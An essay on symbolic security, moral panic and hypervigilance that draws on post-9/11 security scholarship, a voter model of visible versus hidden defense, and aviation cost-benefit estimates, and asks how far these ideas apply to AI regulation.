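# Symbolic security and hypervigilance in AI policy

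## What symbolic security, moral panic and hypervigilance mean

Symbolic security is protection whose main effect is to show that the authorities are doing something, whether or not it reduces the risk. The idea is part of a criticism that sociologists, political scientists and security analysts developed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argued that governments had spent heavily on visible protection, encouraged costly vigilance and neglected cheaper measures that would have done more. Governments and companies have since introduced many rules and promises about artificial intelligence (AI), including audits, warning labels, safety tests and voluntary pledges. Whether the earlier criticism applies to them depends on what the critics meant by symbolic security, moral panic and hypervigilance, three terms that have different origins and need different kinds of evidence.

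Two measures from American aviation show the contrast the critics had in mind. In the months after the September 11 attacks, National Guard troops stood in airports with guns. The security technologist Bruce Schneier pointed out in *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) that the guns had no bullets in them, although the guardsmen carried loaded magazines on their belts, according to an Associated Press report cited by Loss Prevention Magazine. Airlines also fitted reinforced cockpit doors, which keep a hijacker from the controls whether or not anyone in the cabin thinks about them.

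### Symbolic security

The oldest part of the idea comes from political science. Murray Edelman's *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) focused on how politics shapes what people want, fear and think possible, more than on how they get things from government. Edelman tried to explain political quiescence, the silence of a public that might be expected to complain. Some people are silent because they do not care or have given up hope. Others are satisfied, and Edelman distinguished between those who might be satisfied by a resource, such as goods or the freedom to act, and those who might be satisfied by a symbol that someone is suppressing the threat. A law can supply the symbol without the resource, and the public may still go quiet. Edelman called this symbolic reassurance. A 2008 post on Econlib, an economics site, applied the phrase to homeland security, much of which the writer considered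 "a show for the yokels", and Econlib's *a must read* (2010) applied it to financial regulation.

Schneier's term, security theater, is narrower and more disparaging. Barry Popik's *Security Theater* reproduces a passage from *Beyond Fear* (2003) in which Schneier wrote that some countermeasures "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality". The 2009 essay defines the term in much the same way, as measures that make people feel more secure without making them so. A measure that works therefore cannot be theater in Schneier's sense, but it can still reassure in Edelman's, since Edelman took it for granted that policies have value both as symbols and as instruments.

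No sociologist seems to have coined "symbolic security". The law professor Daniel Solove used the phrase in TeachPrivacy's *Symbolic Security* to criticize police searches on the New York subway, and contrasted it with "rational security". The nearest sociological term is probably "purification ritual", which Molotch and Coe (2015), in *Objects of Urban Security Part II*, apply to checkpoints that separate a clean area from a dirty one. "Symbolic security" is best treated as a loose umbrella phrase for what a measure mainly does for its audience. Unlike Schneier's term, it leaves open whether the measure also lowers the risk.

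### Moral panic

A moral panic is a surge of public alarm, out of proportion to the threat, that casts a group or thing as a danger to society. The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the term its standard meaning in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the reaction to seaside skirmishes between two British youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, divides Cohen's account into six steps. First, a condition or group comes to look like a threat to society's values. The mass media then stereotype it. Editors, bishops and politicians speak out against it on moral grounds. Accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions. The authorities work out ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. Finally, the condition fades from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible.

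Moral panics often lead to changes in the law, which connects them to symbolic security. Cohen thought the laws that followed the Mods and Rockers affair were as much a ritual as a way to fix the problem. Critcher, surveying 35 years of later studies, found that the legal changes left by panics are "often symbolic", and that an apparent or symbolic solution is one of the things that end a panic. This is close to Edelman's idea of quiescence, though Critcher draws on case studies of drugs, street crime and child abuse.

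Where Cohen described a sequence, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda (1994) drew up a checklist. Its five items are:

- concern, a raised level of worry that shows up in polls, press coverage and lobbying;
- hostility towards the supposed culprits, whom Cohen called folk devils;
- consensus, across society or a good part of it, that the threat is real and that these people are its cause;
- disproportion, meaning more worry than the objective harm would justify;
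- volatility, since panics erupt suddenly and subside quickly.

In *On the concept of moral panic*, David Garland (2008) adds two features that he thinks Cohen's idea requires. The reaction must have a moral side, including some soul-searching, and people must treat the offence as a symptom of a wider malaise.

The response to the 2001 attacks looks like an obvious case of moral panic. *Enemies Everywhere* (Rothe and Muzzatti, 2004) applies Cohen's stages to American society, and Knowt's study notes summarize its argument as follows. President Bush presented the attackers as enemies of American values, then widened the enemy beyond al-Qaeda. News coverage made terrorism seem imminent, and hostility led to attacks on Muslim communities. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded police powers. The country ended up with closer surveillance of particular communities and a class of "enemy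 combatants" whom the government could detain indefinitely. Rothe and Muzzatti concluded that all five criteria were present.

Specialists had been more hesitant at the time. Six months after the attacks, a journalist asked Goode and two other scholars of moral panics, Joel Best and Philip Jenkins, whether the episode was one. All three declined to use the term, though by Garland's account they noted that the episode fitted the model in most respects. Garland thinks they declined mainly for ethical reasons, because debunking would have been indecent when so many people had been murdered. He grants that uncertainty also played a part, since nobody knew in early 2002 how large the danger was.

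Moral panic may also be a poor fit for terrorism. Polls compiled by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, show fear of terrorism rising and falling with events such as the invasion of Iraq, the capture of Saddam Hussein and the bombings in Madrid and London, but not going away. This persistence is hard to reconcile with the idea that moral panics are volatile. Critcher asks whether a model designed for single nations can apply to terrorism at all. Disproportion is the harder problem, because the concept of moral panic depends on it.

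Judging alarm to be out of proportion requires knowing the size of the threat. Cavanagh (2008) reports a version of this objection from the sociologist Sheldon Ungar, who argues that competing claims about risk are contradictory and ambiguous and cannot be finally settled, so the question of proportion does not arise in the way it does with a moral panic. Some relativists go further and argue that a sociologist who finds a reaction excessive has only measured it against another representation of the world, the sociologist's own.

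Garland answers by separating empirical questions from moral ones. Researchers can find solid ground, "or something close to it", on how often something happens, how much damage it does and even how large a risk it poses, but he accepts that people will go on disagreeing about how grave a moral wrong it is. Goode (2008), in *moral panics and disproportionality*, adds that if nobody can compare alarm with harm, as the critics claim, then nobody can call the alarm reasonable either. Goode also lists signs of a panic, such as atrocity stories that turn out to be false, reporters who present rare outcomes as typical, and politicians who propose to suspend constitutional guarantees. He also compares one harm with another, noting that LSD caused an outrage in 1960s America that alcohol did not, though alcohol can also cause hallucinations and delusions.

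Solove did a sum of this kind for terrorism. He counted 2,928 deaths on US soil over fifteen years, or about 195 a year, and set them against an estimated 30,000 to 40,000 deaths from flu in a good year. As a statement about the record this is fair enough. But fifteen years of deaths are a poor guide to an event worse than any of them, and Solove himself set nuclear and biological weapons apart as the most serious terrorist risks. So Garland's answer seems to me<br>

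 to work much better for frequent harms than for unprecedented ones. Anyone who calls the fear of an AI catastrophe a moral panic has already assumed a figure for the risk, and so has anyone who calls the fear proportionate.

### Hypervigilance

In clinical use, hypervigilance is a symptom of post-traumatic stress disorder in which the patient keeps scanning for danger after it has passed. Schneier (2015), in *Living in a Code Yellow World*, applied the term to American society. He used a color code that the handgun expert Jeff Cooper devised in the 1980s, in which white means being unprepared, yellow means knowing that one's life may be in danger, orange means having identified an adversary, and red means being ready to kill. Schneier argued that people can be in yellow briefly, but that constant alertness harms their health and judgment, and that the United States had been trying to stay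 in yellow since 2001. His example is an off-duty Department of Homeland Security agent who saw a father photographing his daughters, took him for a predator and lectured the family. Mind Hacks' *a war of biases* (2013) quotes the political scientist Alex Braithwaite, who argued that evidence that official appeals to watch and report bring any real gain in security is not widely available, and that such appeals are likely to make public fear worse.

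Applying hypervigilance to a society is an analogy, and Garland records an objection to moral panic that also applies here, that a society is not a person and has no nerves. But the comparison of harms still applies. A society is hypervigilant when the false alarms and avoided activities caused by its sustained watchfulness do more harm than the watchfulness prevents. On that definition, nobody can diagnose hypervigilance from the public mood. Someone has to estimate both harms, and the estimate of prevented harm is usually guesswork.

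There is some reason to look for hypervigilance in institutions before individuals, because an agency with a budget for vigilance does not tend to relax as people do. In *The Response of People to Terrorism*, the US National Research Council (2002) expected ordinary people to relax as time passed without an attack, because most cannot keep worrying about rare events all the time. Its example was the campaign for fallout shelters in the 1950s and 1960s, when government and media urged people to build shelters and about one in 100,000 did.

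### Visibility and effect

The word "theater" conflates whether the public can see a security measure with whether it lowers the risk. All four combinations exist. A reinforced cockpit door is visible and works. The photo ID checks that sprang up in office lobbies are also visible, but Schneier complains that nobody has explained what security they provide. The police work that caught the London plotters who meant to blow up aircraft with liquid explosives was out of public view and worked, and Schneier argues that it would have worked whatever target or explosive they had chosen. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, spent close to $1 billion training staff to spot suspicious behavior, something few passengers would notice. Molotch and Coe cite a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that there was no evidence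 of success. That finding doesn't prove the training failed, but it does show that a measure can't be assumed to work because it is discreet.

A measure might sometimes work because people see it. Jason Mazzone, Solove's co-blogger, defended the subway searches by arguing that regular displays of force help prevent attacks. Solove doubted this because terrorists kept trying to attack aircraft, which were among the better-guarded targets. It is also uncertain whether visible measures reassure people. Cato Institute's *security theater cycle* suggests that visible screening may calm people just after an attack, but that once their initial fear has subsided, it probably does more to remind them of the danger than to reassure them.

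### Four predictions and two rivals

The critics' account can be turned into four predictions about any field after a shock.

1. Officials design measures around the last event. The National Research Council expected every attack, successful or thwarted, to strengthen efforts against attacks of the same kind, and pointed to the random shoe inspections that followed the failed shoe bombing of December 2001. Stewart (2014) describes what came next: plotters moved to liquids and underwear, and after the discovery of a liquid-explosives plot in 2006 the authorities limited liquids. This is substitution, an attacker's switch to another method or target. Copying is not always foolish, since a method that worked once may work again. It goes wrong where switching is cheap.

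2. Governments choose visible measures over more useful ones that fewer people see. Molotch and Coe give the example of training staff to evacuate passengers from a smoke-filled train, which may well save lives but "goes away at the end of the day" and leaves nothing to show. Meyer (2009), in *Constructing Threats and Opportunities After 9/11*, lists other candidates, including language teaching and better training for medical first responders. To prove displacement, though, one must show that the visible measure took money, attention or political will from the other. Meyer's own explanation is partly different: critics of the Bush administration were unwilling or unable to use the attacks to argue for such policies, whereas during the Cold War advocates had used fear of communism to argue for civil rights.

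3. Nobody counts the costs of watchfulness. Some of these fall on the public, in false alarms and in trips not taken. Others fall on the watchers. In an extract from the sociologist Harvey Molotch's book *Against Security*, which Salon (2012) printed, a RAND Corporation report warns that the pressure to notice more items and behaviors makes it harder for screeners to spot even obvious threats, and boredom brings what the sociologist William Freudenburg called an "atrophy of vigilance".

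4. Weak measures outlast the evidence against them. Garland observes that panics leave behind systems of regulation and control that persist long after the episode is over, and Molotch and Coe say the same of airport gates. He also adds a caution. Some of what looks like the residue of panic is a reasonable response to a real problem, as with much of the machinery against child abuse. A fair test therefore needs a measure, published evidence that it does not work, and a record of what the authorities did next.

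Two rival explanations could also explain many of the same weak rules. One is that companies lobby for requirements they can meet at little cost, and legislators agree to them. Theories of compliance in which firms adopt a policy on paper and carry on much as before are similar. This explanation doesn't require a shock or a frightened public. Weak rules passed in quiet times would support it, as would drafts that were weakened after companies objected.

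The other is that governments do too little. Cohen's later work dealt with denial, which Garland treats as the opposite of panic. People in denial say that nothing happened, that it was not what it seemed, or that it was not so bad. Jenkins, one of the sociologists who would not call the reaction of 2001 a panic, had earlier spent a decade arguing that various menaces were exaggerated. When he set out to show the same of child pornography on the internet, he found a real and neglected problem. Where there is denial, a weak but visible rule may not have displaced a better measure, because none was coming, and repealing the rule would not bring one closer.

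## Why a government may favor protection that voters can see

A government can spend too much on visible protection even if nobody panics. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror*, derived this result from a model of voters, a government and a terrorist organization. In the model, the government overspends because voters can check some kinds of protection but not others.

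### A model of visible and hidden defense

In the model, the government has two kinds of defense. Observable defenses work against a single tactic, as airport checkpoints do against hijacking. General defenses, such as recruiting informants or tracing money, are unobservable and work against whatever the group is planning. (Air marshals fit neither category, because they guard against one tactic but wear plain clothes.) The terrorists have several tactics and switch to another when the government defends against one. Voters want security, but the government may care less about terrorism than they do, or prefer to use public money for its own benefit, which economists call rent-seeking.

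Voters can see security measures such as checkpoints, but they cannot tell how hard the government is working out of sight. A year without an attack may reflect good intelligence work or luck, and an attack may succeed even when the government is diligent. If voters base their decisions on the measures they can see, a government that wants reelection will provide them, and Bueno de Mesquita finds that it provides more than is socially optimal.

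A simplified version, in notation that is not Bueno de Mesquita's, shows the steps. Let *vᵢ* be visible spending against tactic *i*, *h* hidden spending, *d* the money the government diverts to its own ends, and *B* the budget:

Σ*vᵢ* + *h* + *d* = *B*

Attackers choose the tactic that promises the most damage, so expected damage is

*D* = maxᵢ *Lᵢ*(*vᵢ*, *h*)

where *Lᵢ* is the expected damage from tactic *i*, which falls as either kind of spending rises. Taking the maximum is what brings in substitution. Once the attackers' best option is a different tactic, further spending against the old one no longer lowers *D*.

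The security-maximizing budget diverts nothing and makes *D* as small as possible. The government maximizes something else:

*U* = *W* × *R* + *d* − *λD*

Here *W* is the value of another term, *R* is 1 if voters reelect the government and 0 if they do not, and *λ* is the weight the government gives to damage. Voters reelect it only if total visible spending reaches some level *V\**. Hidden spending has no effect on *R*, so the government adds a unit of it only if *λ* times the resulting fall in *D* exceeds 1, the value of a diverted unit. When *λ* is small, the government spends little or nothing on hidden protection. Voters foresee this and set *V\** based on the hidden protection they expect, which is less than they want.

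In a hypothetical example, a government has a budget of 10 units. Without any defenses, an attack on aircraft would do 100 points of damage, and an attack on any of four other targets would do 60. Each unit of visible spending reduces the damage at one target by 10 points. Each unit of hidden spending reduces the damage at every target by 5 percent, so six units reduce it by 30 percent. The government values a diverted unit as much as six points of avoided damage.

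| Budget | Visible | Hidden | Diverted | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for security | 4 | 6 | 0 | 42 |
| Government's choice if voters demand nothing | 4 | 0 | 6 | 60 |
| Budget that wins reelection | 10 | 0 | 0 | 48 |

The first four visible units go to aircraft and reduce the damage there to 60, the same as at the other targets. Guarding only aircraft beyond that point achieves nothing, because attackers would choose another target. Each further visible unit must therefore be spread across all five targets and lowers the damage by only 2 points, whereas the first hidden unit lowers it by 3. An honest planner would spend the other six units on hidden protection. This government would divert them instead, because a hidden unit never reduces the damage by more than 5 points and a diverted unit is worth 6 to the government. Voters are better off demanding that it spend all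 10 units on visible protection, and it will comply as long as another term is worth at least four units to it.

In this example, the budget that wins reelection is worse than the best one but better than what voters would get by demanding nothing, so it makes sense for them to insist on checkpoints. If they stopped, they would be less safe, unless somebody also found a way to verify the hidden work.

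More targets make the problem worse. With nine alternatives to aircraft instead of four, the budget that wins reelection leaves damage at 54, while the best budget still leaves it at 42. Bueno de Mesquita likewise finds that the distortion is particularly severe when terrorists have many tactics to choose from, and when governments put great weight on rents or care less about counterterrorism than voters do. As a remedy, he suggests that voters make reelection more valuable, for example by asking less of the government on matters other than security.

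### What American voters have rewarded

The model is a piece of reasoning, and whether real voters behave this way is a separate matter. Much of the evidence comes from natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined election results, disaster damage and federal spending for American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, which the government pays after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood control and contingency planning. Their basic equation was

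Voteₜ = county + year + *β*₁Damage + *β*₂Relief + *β*₃Preparedness + *β*₄Voteₜ₋₁ + error

where Vote is the share won by the president's party. The county and year terms remove lasting differences between counties and national swings, so the estimates rest on changes in spending within a county.

Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in vote share, or one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet preparedness seems to have been the better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in all. The standard error they report would allow a total anywhere from roughly $3 to $27, but even $3 would be a good return. From 1985 to 2004,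 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that voters reward money they receive, not necessarily whatever they can see. Only relief paid directly to individuals won votes. Relief for whole communities, such as money to clear debris, won none, though debris in the street is hard to overlook. Large preparedness projects won no more votes than small ones. However, Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they could not fully test whether visibility matters. They suggested that airport security, which everyone notices, may be "the exception that proves the rule", but they had no data on aviation.

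Excluding grants to firefighters, spending on natural disaster preparedness fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall to a shift in priorities towards terrorism. Including the firefighter grants, most of which were related to terrorism, the total rose to $3.55. The timing fits well with the idea that spending on terrorism displaced spending on natural disasters, but it does not prove that one program took the other's money, and some equipment bought to counter terrorism would also be useful in a flood.

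*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes Healy and Malhotra's conclusion that voters are myopic. Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69 percent said the government should put disaster prevention first, and 20 percent said relief. Prevention kept its lead after respondents read opposing arguments, and majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose it. Survey respondents give up nothing by choosing prevention, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

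The two findings are compatible if voters want prevention but seldom hear who has funded it, which Gilens and colleagues consider likely. Politicians may also misjudge voters. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* reports a survey experiment in which the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but state legislators said they were less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief.

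On this reading, the evidence fits Bueno de Mesquita's model more closely, because the problem is what voters can observe rather than what they want. It also suggests that officials could try to make useful work more visible. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) did something similar with Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the planning. Healy and Malhotra found that between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percent better in those counties than elsewhere. They call the result only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

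### Fear, and who drives it

Fear can push spending in the same direction. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, argues that people feeling strong emotion attend to how bad an outcome would be and not to how likely it is, which he calls probability neglect. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, report two experiments. In one, people given a vivid description of the cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water would pay about the same to remove it even when the risk was ten times as large. In the other, people asked for about the same payment to accept a painful but harmless electric shock whether its chance was 1 percent or 100 percent. Such fear can spread through an availability cascade. People judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and each person who voices alarm makes the danger more familiar to the next,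 while doubters keep quiet to protect their reputations. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, accept that campaigns that start cascades sometimes do good, but want to insulate civil servants from mass demands for new rules.

Neither mechanism by itself favors a visible measure over a hidden one, but the chance to take credit does. Zeckhauser and Sunstein observe that excessive preventive action is especially likely when those who take it can get credit for responding, and a minister can hardly take credit for an informant the public has never heard of. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) criticize Sunstein's approach in *Fear of Democracy*, pointing out that rules about risk also endorse one contested view of how to live over another, which expert cost-benefit analysis leaves out. The public may therefore reject the experts' ranking of risks because of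 its values, and not only because it miscalculates.

Scholars disagree about whether the public or its leaders drove the overreaction to terrorism. In a paper for the Cato Institute, the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart say that the public drove it and officials mostly followed. They note that after 2001 the share of Americans worried that they or a relative would become a victim of terrorism stayed near 40 percent, even as officials predicted imminent attacks less often. Mueller and Stewart compare this with the fear of communists inside the United States. About 40 percent of the public considered them a great danger in 1954, and 30 percent still did in the mid-1970s, even though the press had stopped writing about them.

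In *Terrorism and the Politics of Fear* (2006), the sociologist David Altheide argued that decision makers promoted and used the public's beliefs about danger to reach their own goals, and that news organizations spread the message because fear is good entertainment.

Mueller and Stewart's polls show that fear can last without much prompting, but they do not show how it began. One of their poll series also gives Altheide some support, because the share of Americans who named terrorism as the country's most important problem jumped when officials warned of an imminent attack before the 2004 election. Schneier's 2009 essay took a middle position, that security theater comes from the interaction between a frightened public and leaders who need to do something. That seems the most plausible account of checkpoints, but it explains less well why a government picks one response over another.

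The 2003 invasion of Iraq is an example. Nobody found evidence that Iraq was behind the attacks of 2001, and the American public was not calling for an invasion before the administration began to argue for one. A group of conservative foreign-policy thinkers and former officials had been urging the removal of Saddam Hussein since the late 1990s, but George W. Bush campaigned for president on a "humble" foreign policy. The attacks strengthened this group against its rivals in the government because they seemed to confirm its belief that hostile states were a danger and that the United States should use its power against them. On this account, public fear made it possible for the government to act, but the group determined what the government did.

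The same process can produce useful policy. In January 2005, experts called the poor flood defenses of California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, and the next year 64 percent of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, as Healy and Malhotra recount. The hurricane had not touched California, but it made the danger easy to imagine, and engineers already knew which levees needed work. Voters' concern may fade quickly, however. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2 percent of the city's voters ranked flood protection as their top concern.

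If an AI system helped to cause a disaster, the response might likewise depend on who had a plan ready. People who want to prevent humans from losing control of AI could gain influence even from a disaster with a different cause, such as an attack by people using an AI system. So could officials who want a faster military build-up. After a large enough shock, governments may adopt measures that have little to do with the event, and carry them out badly. This differs from the critics' first prediction, that officials design measures around the last event.

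### The case for visible measures

The simplest argument for visible measures is that they can deter attackers, as Mazzone argued about the subway searches. A hidden defense may catch an attacker, but he must know about a defense to be deterred by it. In the numerical example, the first four units of visible spending are the best investment of all, because aircraft are the most damaging target and the attackers' alternatives are worse for them. Deterrence may reduce harm or only move it elsewhere, depending on how good those alternatives are for the attackers.

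Visible measures can also be worth having because they calm people, as Schneier (2007), who coined the term "security theater", argued in *In Praise of Security Theater*. He described a hospital that put electronic bracelets on newborn babies, which set off an alarm if anyone carried a baby out of the maternity ward. About 233 abductions had occurred in the United States in 22 years, or one for every 375,000 births, whereas one baby in 145 died in infancy. Schneier thought the bracelets were there mainly to reassure mothers, who could relax a little when a doctor took the baby away for a test, and he considered them worthwhile because they were cheap and the fear exceeded the danger. He said much the same of tamper-resistant drug packaging, which a poisoner can defeat with a syringe, and of the National Guard troops in airports, who were "probably the right thing" for a nervous public.

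Schneier says reassurance helps only when people feel less safe than they are. Someone too afraid to fly, for example, may drive instead, which is more dangerous. The same measure does harm when people already feel safer than they are. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, an account of one of his talks, records an objection from the audience that if the danger later grows, people may still feel reassured and underestimate it. Schneier also concedes that politicians and companies usually use security theater to avoid the hard work of making people secure.

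Visible protection against terrorism may not even calm people. Mueller and Stewart cite evidence that armed guards and high walls, which make people feel less vulnerable to crime, can leave them tense and suspicious when the threat is terrorism. By their count, the United States increased its spending on domestic security by more than $1 trillion after 2001, and Americans felt no safer. They conclude that if nothing officials do will reduce the fear, officials are free to spend the money where it saves the most lives. Bueno de Mesquita's model suggests that officials may not have that freedom, because voters who remain afraid can still vote out a government whose precautions they cannot see.

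### Which assumptions hold for AI

Voters can see an AI law, a warning label or a signed pledge such as the 2026 White House Accord, but they can hardly see whether a government's technical staff are able to evaluate an AI model or how well a company guards its models against theft. Governments also want the growth and military advantage that AI may bring, so they may care less about its risks than voters do. AI fits the theoretical model in both respects, and this difference in concern is one of the conditions that make the distortion worse.

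The electoral reward is less certain in AI policy. The government in the model expects to lose office if it neglects visible security. If few people choose a candidate because of AI, officials have little reason to produce too many visible rules, and lobbying or neglect becomes a likelier explanation for weak rules. The model's fixed budget is also doubtful here, because companies bear much of the cost of complying with an AI rule, whereas checkpoints and informants compete for public money. A weak rule may still displace better work by using up legislators' attention or the time a company's staff have for safety.

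Substitution applies only to some AI risks. Criminals who use AI for fraud or hacking can move to another model when one company blocks them, so protecting a single product may achieve little. When software wrongly rejects job applicants, there is no attacker who could switch, so testing that software remains useful. The same is true of other visible measures aimed at one kind of accident or error. However, if a rule covers only some products, a company may redesign its product to fall outside the rule, with much the same effect as an attacker switching models.

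The largest difference between the model and AI policy is that the government in the model knows how much hidden work it is doing. With AI, much of the hidden work takes place inside companies, which know more than the government about what their models can do and how carefully they have tested them. The government therefore has the same trouble judging developers that voters have judging the government. It can demand a published safety policy or an audit report, since it can check that the document exists, but a company that would rather spend its money elsewhere has reason to supply the document and skimp on the work behind it. Voters see only that the government obtained a document. Inspectors with access to a company's models and records could narrow the government's information gap and reduce the harm it causes, as verifying hidden work would in the numerical example, where damage would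 fall from 48 to 42. But inspectors have to be able to recognize good safety work, and for some AI risks even the developers may not know which precautions work. In those cases, nobody can say what the security-maximizing budget would be.

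## Airport security after 9/11

Aviation is one of the few fields in which anyone has tried to work out, measure by measure, what a security-maximizing budget would contain. Many of the estimates come from Mark Stewart and John Mueller, whose method compares what a measure costs with what it is likely to prevent. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, express it as

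Net benefit = (*p* × *L* × Δ*R*) − *C*

Here *p* is the yearly probability of an attack that would succeed without the measure, *L* is the loss from such an attack, Δ*R* is the share of the risk that the measure removes, and *C* is the measure's yearly cost.

### Cockpit doors and air marshals

In 2008 Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, had made a simpler calculation that counted only lives:

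Cost per life saved = *C* / (Δ*R* × yearly deaths without the measure)

They applied it to two defenses against a repeat of September 11, in which hijackers seize an airliner and crash it into a building. Reinforced cockpit doors cost about $40 million a year and, by their estimate, removed 16.67 percent of the risk. With 300 deaths a year to prevent, the doors would save 50 lives at $800,000 each. Federal air marshals, the armed officers who fly in plain clothes, cost about $900 million a year and removed an estimated 1.67 percent of the risk, which would save five lives at $180 million each. American regulators typically accept a cost of up to $1 million to $10 million per life saved, a limit that the doors met and the marshals far exceeded.

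The cost estimates are the firmest part of the analysis. The Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the doors would cost $300 million to $500 million over ten years, including fuel for the extra weight. The figure for marshals combines a budget of $719 million with the $195 million that airlines said they lost by giving them free seats. The estimate of 300 deaths a year is based on the assumption that, without the new security, terrorists would repeat September 11 once a decade. Stewart and Mueller could have defended a figure near zero, since hijackers had killed nobody inside the United States in the years before 2001, but they chose an assumption that favored the measures.

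The risk reductions are mostly based on judgment. Stewart and Mueller assumed that all the precautions before boarding, from intelligence to checkpoints, would halve the risk. They divided the other half equally among the cockpit doors, passenger and crew resistance, and an air marshal if one was on board, so each accounts for a sixth of the total. Marshals probably flew on about 5 percent of flights, but Stewart and Mueller used 10 percent because marshals might choose the riskier flights, which reduces the marshals' sixth to 1.67 percent.

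No data support the equal shares, but they need not be accurate for the comparison to hold. Marshals cost 22.5 times as much as the doors and covered a tenth of the flights, so each life they saved cost 225 times as much, whatever number of deaths is assumed. To match the doors' cost per life saved, a marshal on board would have to be 225 times as effective as a locked door. The assumed number of deaths does affect whether a measure is worth its cost. If terrorists would repeat the attack once a century instead of once a decade, the doors would cost $8 million per life saved and would barely be worth it.

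Resistance by passengers and crew costs almost no money. Before 2001, passengers and crew cooperated with hijackers because most hijackings ended in negotiation. The people on United Flight 93 fought back after learning what had happened to the other aircraft, and passengers on later flights helped subdue a man with a bomb in his shoes and another with one in his underwear. *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026) quotes Schneier as saying that reinforced cockpit doors and passengers' readiness to fight are still the most consequential improvements since the attacks.

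Pilots have to open the cockpit doors during long flights for meals and toilet breaks, and a trained team might rush the cockpit in seconds. Stewart and Mueller examined a light folding barrier that the crew puts across the aisle before opening the door. Fitting one to every American airliner would cost about $13.5 million a year. They set the net benefit at zero and solved for *p* to find the attack rate at which a measure starts to pay for itself. With a loss of $50 billion per attack and a risk reduction of 5 percent, the barrier would be worthwhile if there were one otherwise successful attack every 200 years. Air marshals, who by then cost $1.2 billion a year and removed about 1 percent of the risk, would be worthwhile only if there were more than two such attacks a year.

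They also priced a different mix, with barriers on every aircraft, twice the budget for training pilots to carry guns, and a quarter of the existing spending on marshals. It would remove 5.8 percent of the risk. Keeping all the marshals as well would raise that to 5.9 percent, for another $900 million a year. This is close to what the critics of symbolic security had in mind, an expensive program alongside cheaper ones that did more. But marshals work undercover, so a preference for measures that voters can see does not easily explain the spending on them.

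### Bombs carried by passengers

Cockpit doors do nothing to stop a bomb in the cabin. Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, considered 18 obstacles to such an attack, including the chances that the bomb would fail and that the aircraft would survive the explosion. If obstacle *i* stops a plot with probability *qᵢ*, and the obstacles work independently, the chance that at least one of them stops it is

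1 − (1 − *q₁*)(1 − *q₂*) … (1 − *q₁₈*)

Stewart and Mueller estimated that aviation security measures together had a 93 percent chance of stopping a bomb attack by terrorists who had not been deterred. Because there are few data on the separate probabilities, they translated verbal judgments into numbers, so that "probably not" became 25 percent and "almost certainly not" became 5 percent. They then removed one measure at a time and recalculated the total. Removing air marshals lowered it by 0.07 percentage points. Assuming a 15 percent chance each year of an attempt by undeterred terrorists and a loss of $25 billion, the marshals' benefit was about $2.6 million. Stewart and Mueller assigned $105.5 million of the marshals' cost to stopping bombs, so each dollar bought about two cents of benefit.

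The table gives their ratios for the main measures. The column on visibility is a rough addition to their figures.

| Measure | Can passengers see it? | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance by passengers and crew | Only in an attack | $140 |
| FBI-led task forces and police | Mostly not | $0.69 |
| VIPR patrols | Yes | $0.69 |
| Bomb-sniffing dogs | Yes | $0.44 |
| No-fly list and pre-screening | No | $0.31 |
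| Checkpoints and document checks | Yes | $0.15 |
| Intelligence | No | $0.12 |
| Behavior detection officers | Hardly | $0.05 |
| Air marshals | No | $0.02 |

VIPR patrols (the V stands for "visible") are mixed teams of marshals, inspectors, explosives specialists and local police who make a show of force at airports. They did as well as the FBI and far better than plainclothes marshals. Intelligence, the standard example of useful hidden work, did slightly worse than the checkpoints. Whether the public can see a measure is therefore a poor guide to its value. The comparison may be unfair to intelligence, though, because it includes only plots to bomb aircraft from the cabin.

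The patrols and the dogs passed a lenient test. Stewart and Mueller accepted any ratio above 0.33, although a ratio below one means that a measure costs more than the losses it prevents. They borrowed the idea from British safety regulators, who expect a precaution to be taken unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The 15 percent attack rate is also generous. It is rounded up from two attempts in 16 years, and neither bomber boarded his flight in the United States. The last suspected attempt to carry a bomb onto a plane in the United States had been more than 30 years earlier, which suggests a rate of about 3.3 percent. At that rate, the ratio for VIPR patrols drops to about 0.15, so they fail too.

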